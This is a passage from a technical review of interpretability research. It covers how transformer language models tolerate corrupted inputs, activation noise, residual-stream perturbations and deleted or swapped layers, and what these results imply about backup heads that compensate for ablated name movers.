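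When zeros replaced some of the numbers, the 10-layer model predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time at 10% corruption, 67% at 30% and 23% at 50%. A correct prediction does not prove that the model restored anything, because the intact numbers may be enough. In a sequence with a constant step, the last two numbers determine the next one. The experimenters never corrupted the last number, and at 30% corruption the one before it is intact about 70% of the time.

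Garg and Beck traced the recovery through the layers by running the model on the corrupted sequence and pasting in activations from the clean run, either at the corrupted positions or at the others. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, pasting at a corrupted position changed the correct logit about 20 times as much as pasting elsewhere. By the fourth or fifth layer, pasting at the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and in late layers nearly all the effect came from the final position. The large models showed a similar shift. But any transformer that predicts from its final position has to move information there, so the same shift would occur if the model carried the error forward without correcting it.

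When the 10-layer model answered correctly despite the corruption, its state at the final position had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the clean run's state at every layer. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. In the successful cases, the state at the final position stayed close to normal throughout, so later layers had little to repair there. The large models showed this pattern less consistently. Under mild corruption, their successful and failed runs often stayed about equally close to the clean run.

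Garg and Beck also disabled some or all of the eight heads in one layer of the 10-layer model by making them attend equally to every available position. They repeated this for each layer and averaged the results:

| Numbers replaced by zero | No heads disabled | 4 disabled | 6 disabled | 8 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 93.9% | 95.3% |
| 30% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 65.0% |
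| 50% | 22.6% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Accuracy hardly changed. It was averaged over ten layers, but if disabling just one of them had ruined every prediction, the average in the top row would still have fallen to about 85%. The recovery therefore doesn't depend on selective attention in any single layer. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the remaining heads compensated or worked as they had before.

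Garg and Beck call the restoration spontaneous because they trained the small models only on clean sequences. But they used a dropout rate of 0.1, so these models had learned to predict with noisy activations. The large models' training data probably included plenty of noisy text, since web pages contain typos, missing words and stray sentences.

Corrupted input differs from ablation partly because models see noisy text during training. A model that predicts well despite typos has a lower training error, so gradient descent directly optimizes for that tolerance. Corruption also enters through the text, so every component computes its output from the same damaged input. Ablation leaves the text intact but makes one component's output inconsistent with the others. A model could therefore handle misspelled prompts well and still respond erratically to a missing head.

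Garg and Beck trained the 10-layer model further on sequences with half the numbers zeroed. Afterward, its accuracy fell to 50% at a corruption rate of 90%, compared with 40% before, and its accuracy on clean sequences stayed above 99%. The model had evidently not learned most of the achievable tolerance from ordinary training, even with dropout.

### Noise that the model can report

Signs of corrupted text remain in the network's later layers, even when the answer is unchanged. On the science questions, a simple classifier using the large models' activations distinguished corrupted prompts from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.95 in the first layer and about 0.99 in the last layer tested.

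The same is true of noise that experimenters inject directly. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, May 2026), a study from the nonprofit LawZero, reports an experiment on four models. The researchers showed each model a pair of sentences, disturbed its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence they had disturbed. At every layer, they either zeroed random entries of the attention and MLP outputs, as dropout does, or added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve). Once the disturbance was strong enough, all four models reached about 80% accuracy or more, compared with 50% for guessing, and the two Qwen models reached 100%. According to the models' technical manuals, their developers used neither kind of disturbance in training.

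A disturbance might make the model name the affected sentence whatever the question. To check for this, a control experiment used an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. Accuracy stayed above 95% until the dropout rate passed a limit between 46% and 84%, depending on the model. This does not by itself show robustness, because the other sentence was intact, and a model that could read only that sentence could still answer by elimination.

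These results show that an abnormal internal state can leave a trace that reaches the output, even if the model wasn't trained on such states. A backup that switches on only when something fails would need such a signal. But Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed every layer over a whole sentence, and removing a single head may leave a much fainter trace.

Recognition also requires much less than compensation. A model can report a disturbance if its output differs in some consistent way when the disturbance is present. Later components can compensate for a missing name mover only by raising the logit of the particular name it would have supplied. A model could do either without the other. For example, if later layers cancelled a disturbance completely, the model could no longer report it.

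### Small disturbances of the residual stream

Smaller disturbances often have almost no effect on the output. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the activations A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, at the last position. They replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

and raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps, which moves the state in a straight line from one prompt to the other. For unrelated prompts, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two that differ only in ending with "mist" or "dust", the output changed almost steadily, which they take to mean that both lie in the same region.

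The experiment was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the output changed almost in proportion to α. The jump became sharper as training progressed, and it was sharper in larger models. Stable regions are therefore learned in the loose sense that they develop during training, but this doesn't show that training selected them for robustness. Learning to give distinct predictions for distinct contexts could produce the same sharp boundaries.

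The stable regions count against the version of the artifact view in which being off-distribution is enough to make later layers erratic. Probably no text produces a state partway between those of two unrelated prompts, yet the model responds to such a state in an orderly way.

Each disturbance in that experiment pointed toward another real activation. Comparisons with random directions show that direction matters as well as size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) summarises several such comparisons, including Gurnee's finding that replacing an early activation with a sparse autoencoder's approximation of it changed GPT-2's predictions more than replacing it with a random vector equally far from the original. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the effect was not unusually large compared with more realistic baselines, so random vectors may be an especially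 mild disturbance. Lindsey found that removing a feature did significantly more harm than doubling it, although both change the activation by the same amount. This is relevant to ablation, which also removes something the network was using.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied the effect of direction more systematically. They rotated the activation after an early layer, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the residual stream moved near the end of the network. For each direction, they recorded the angle at which this movement crossed a threshold. Some directions represented concepts such as gender, which they computed by averaging the differences between activations on pairs like "He ran home" and "She ran home". In Gemma-2-9B, rotating toward gender or wealth moved the late residual stream further than rotating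 toward a random direction, at every angle and on most prompts.

They then rotated toward mixtures of two directions and described the results with an exponent p. If the two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture reaches the threshold at an angle given by

sin(mixture angle) / sin(single angle) = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2 the ratio is 1, so the model responds to the mixture as it does to either pure direction. The median exponent for concept directions was about 2.3, which gives a ratio of 1.05. The mixture has to go about 5% further than a pure direction, so there is a small preference for pure concepts. Concept directions gave exponents above 2 in all six models tested. In Gemma-2-9B, the controls, including random directions and averaged differences between unrelated prompts, stayed close to 2.

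Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction that suppresses meaningless mixtures and lets individual features through, as theories of superposition predict. They acknowledge that the flat response could instead come from learned robustness or from a mechanism that returns unusual states to familiar ones. Under all three interpretations, the network damps meaningless disturbances best. A name mover's output carries a specific name, so it is a poor match for a meaningless disturbance.

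### Deleted and swapped layers

At the other extreme, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models or swapped two neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of ordinary text, the altered models kept between 72% and 95% of the original accuracy, except when the change involved layers at the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) also reports that deleting any layer except the first barely raised prediction error.

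Lad and colleagues found that swapping two adjacent middle layers did less harm than deleting one. In a network with layers 1 to 5, the swap gives the order 1-2-4-3-5 and the deletion gives 1-2-4-5, so the only difference is whether layer 3 runs late or not at all. The late layer's contribution was apparently still useful, as one would expect if neighbouring layers refine the same estimate.

*No Free Swap* (2026) extends the test to all 276 pairs of layers in GPT-2 medium. The most interchangeable pairs were in the middle of the network, especially among layers 4 to 8, and swaps involving the first or the late layers changed the predictions most. These results fit iterative inference better in the middle layers than near the end of the network, where the best-studied backup heads are.

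GPT-2 was more robust to these interventions than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout made GPT-2 more redundant, but they note that its layers also contain fewer parameters, so each deletion removes less. They did not separate these two possible causes or compare either deletion or swapping with a random disturbance of the same size.

Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, did control for size and followed the effect through training. In six training runs of Pythia-160M, they skipped one layer at a time and counted how often the model's top prediction changed. It changed 29% of the time early in training, at step 14,000, and 37% of the time at the end, at step 143,000. The figure rose in every run, but it should have fallen if the model was learning to tolerate missing layers.

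But the missing contributions had also grown, from 39% to 59% of the residual stream's size. When Tao and colleagues scaled the disturbances to the same relative size at both points in training, the change in the output probabilities was about 9% smaller at the end. The later layers had become slightly better at absorbing a disturbance of a given size, even though skipping a layer now did more damage. In OLMo-2 7B, skipping a layer did somewhat less damage late in training. The team also tested disturbances in random directions and contributions shuffled between tokens. The response depended on the direction of the disturbance, but they did not identify any compensation specific to the missing contribution.

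### From noise to a missing head

Most of these experiments measured only the total change in output, which is not enough to identify self-repair. A prediction can survive an ablation without self-repair if the correct token was far enough ahead. A flat response to noise is also ambiguous, because later layers may be cancelling the disturbance or just failing to amplify it. To tell which, researchers would have to record the direct effects of later components in the noise experiments, as Rushing and Nanda did for ablations.

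Depth also limits the comparison. The flat response is more pronounced when more layers separate the disturbance from the measurement, and most of the evidence for it comes from disturbances applied after the first few layers. The name movers in GPT-2 small are in layers 9 and 10, and the last layer is 11, so there is little room for gradual damping.

Tolerance of noise makes it more plausible that later layers keep working normally after a single head is ablated, since one head's output is usually a small part of the residual stream. Heads that copy names on ordinary text could then keep copying them. But general damping cannot explain why the backup heads respond strongly to the loss of the name movers and much less to other ablations that do at least as much damage. That selectivity requires a connection between the name movers and the backup heads, which noise experiments do not test.
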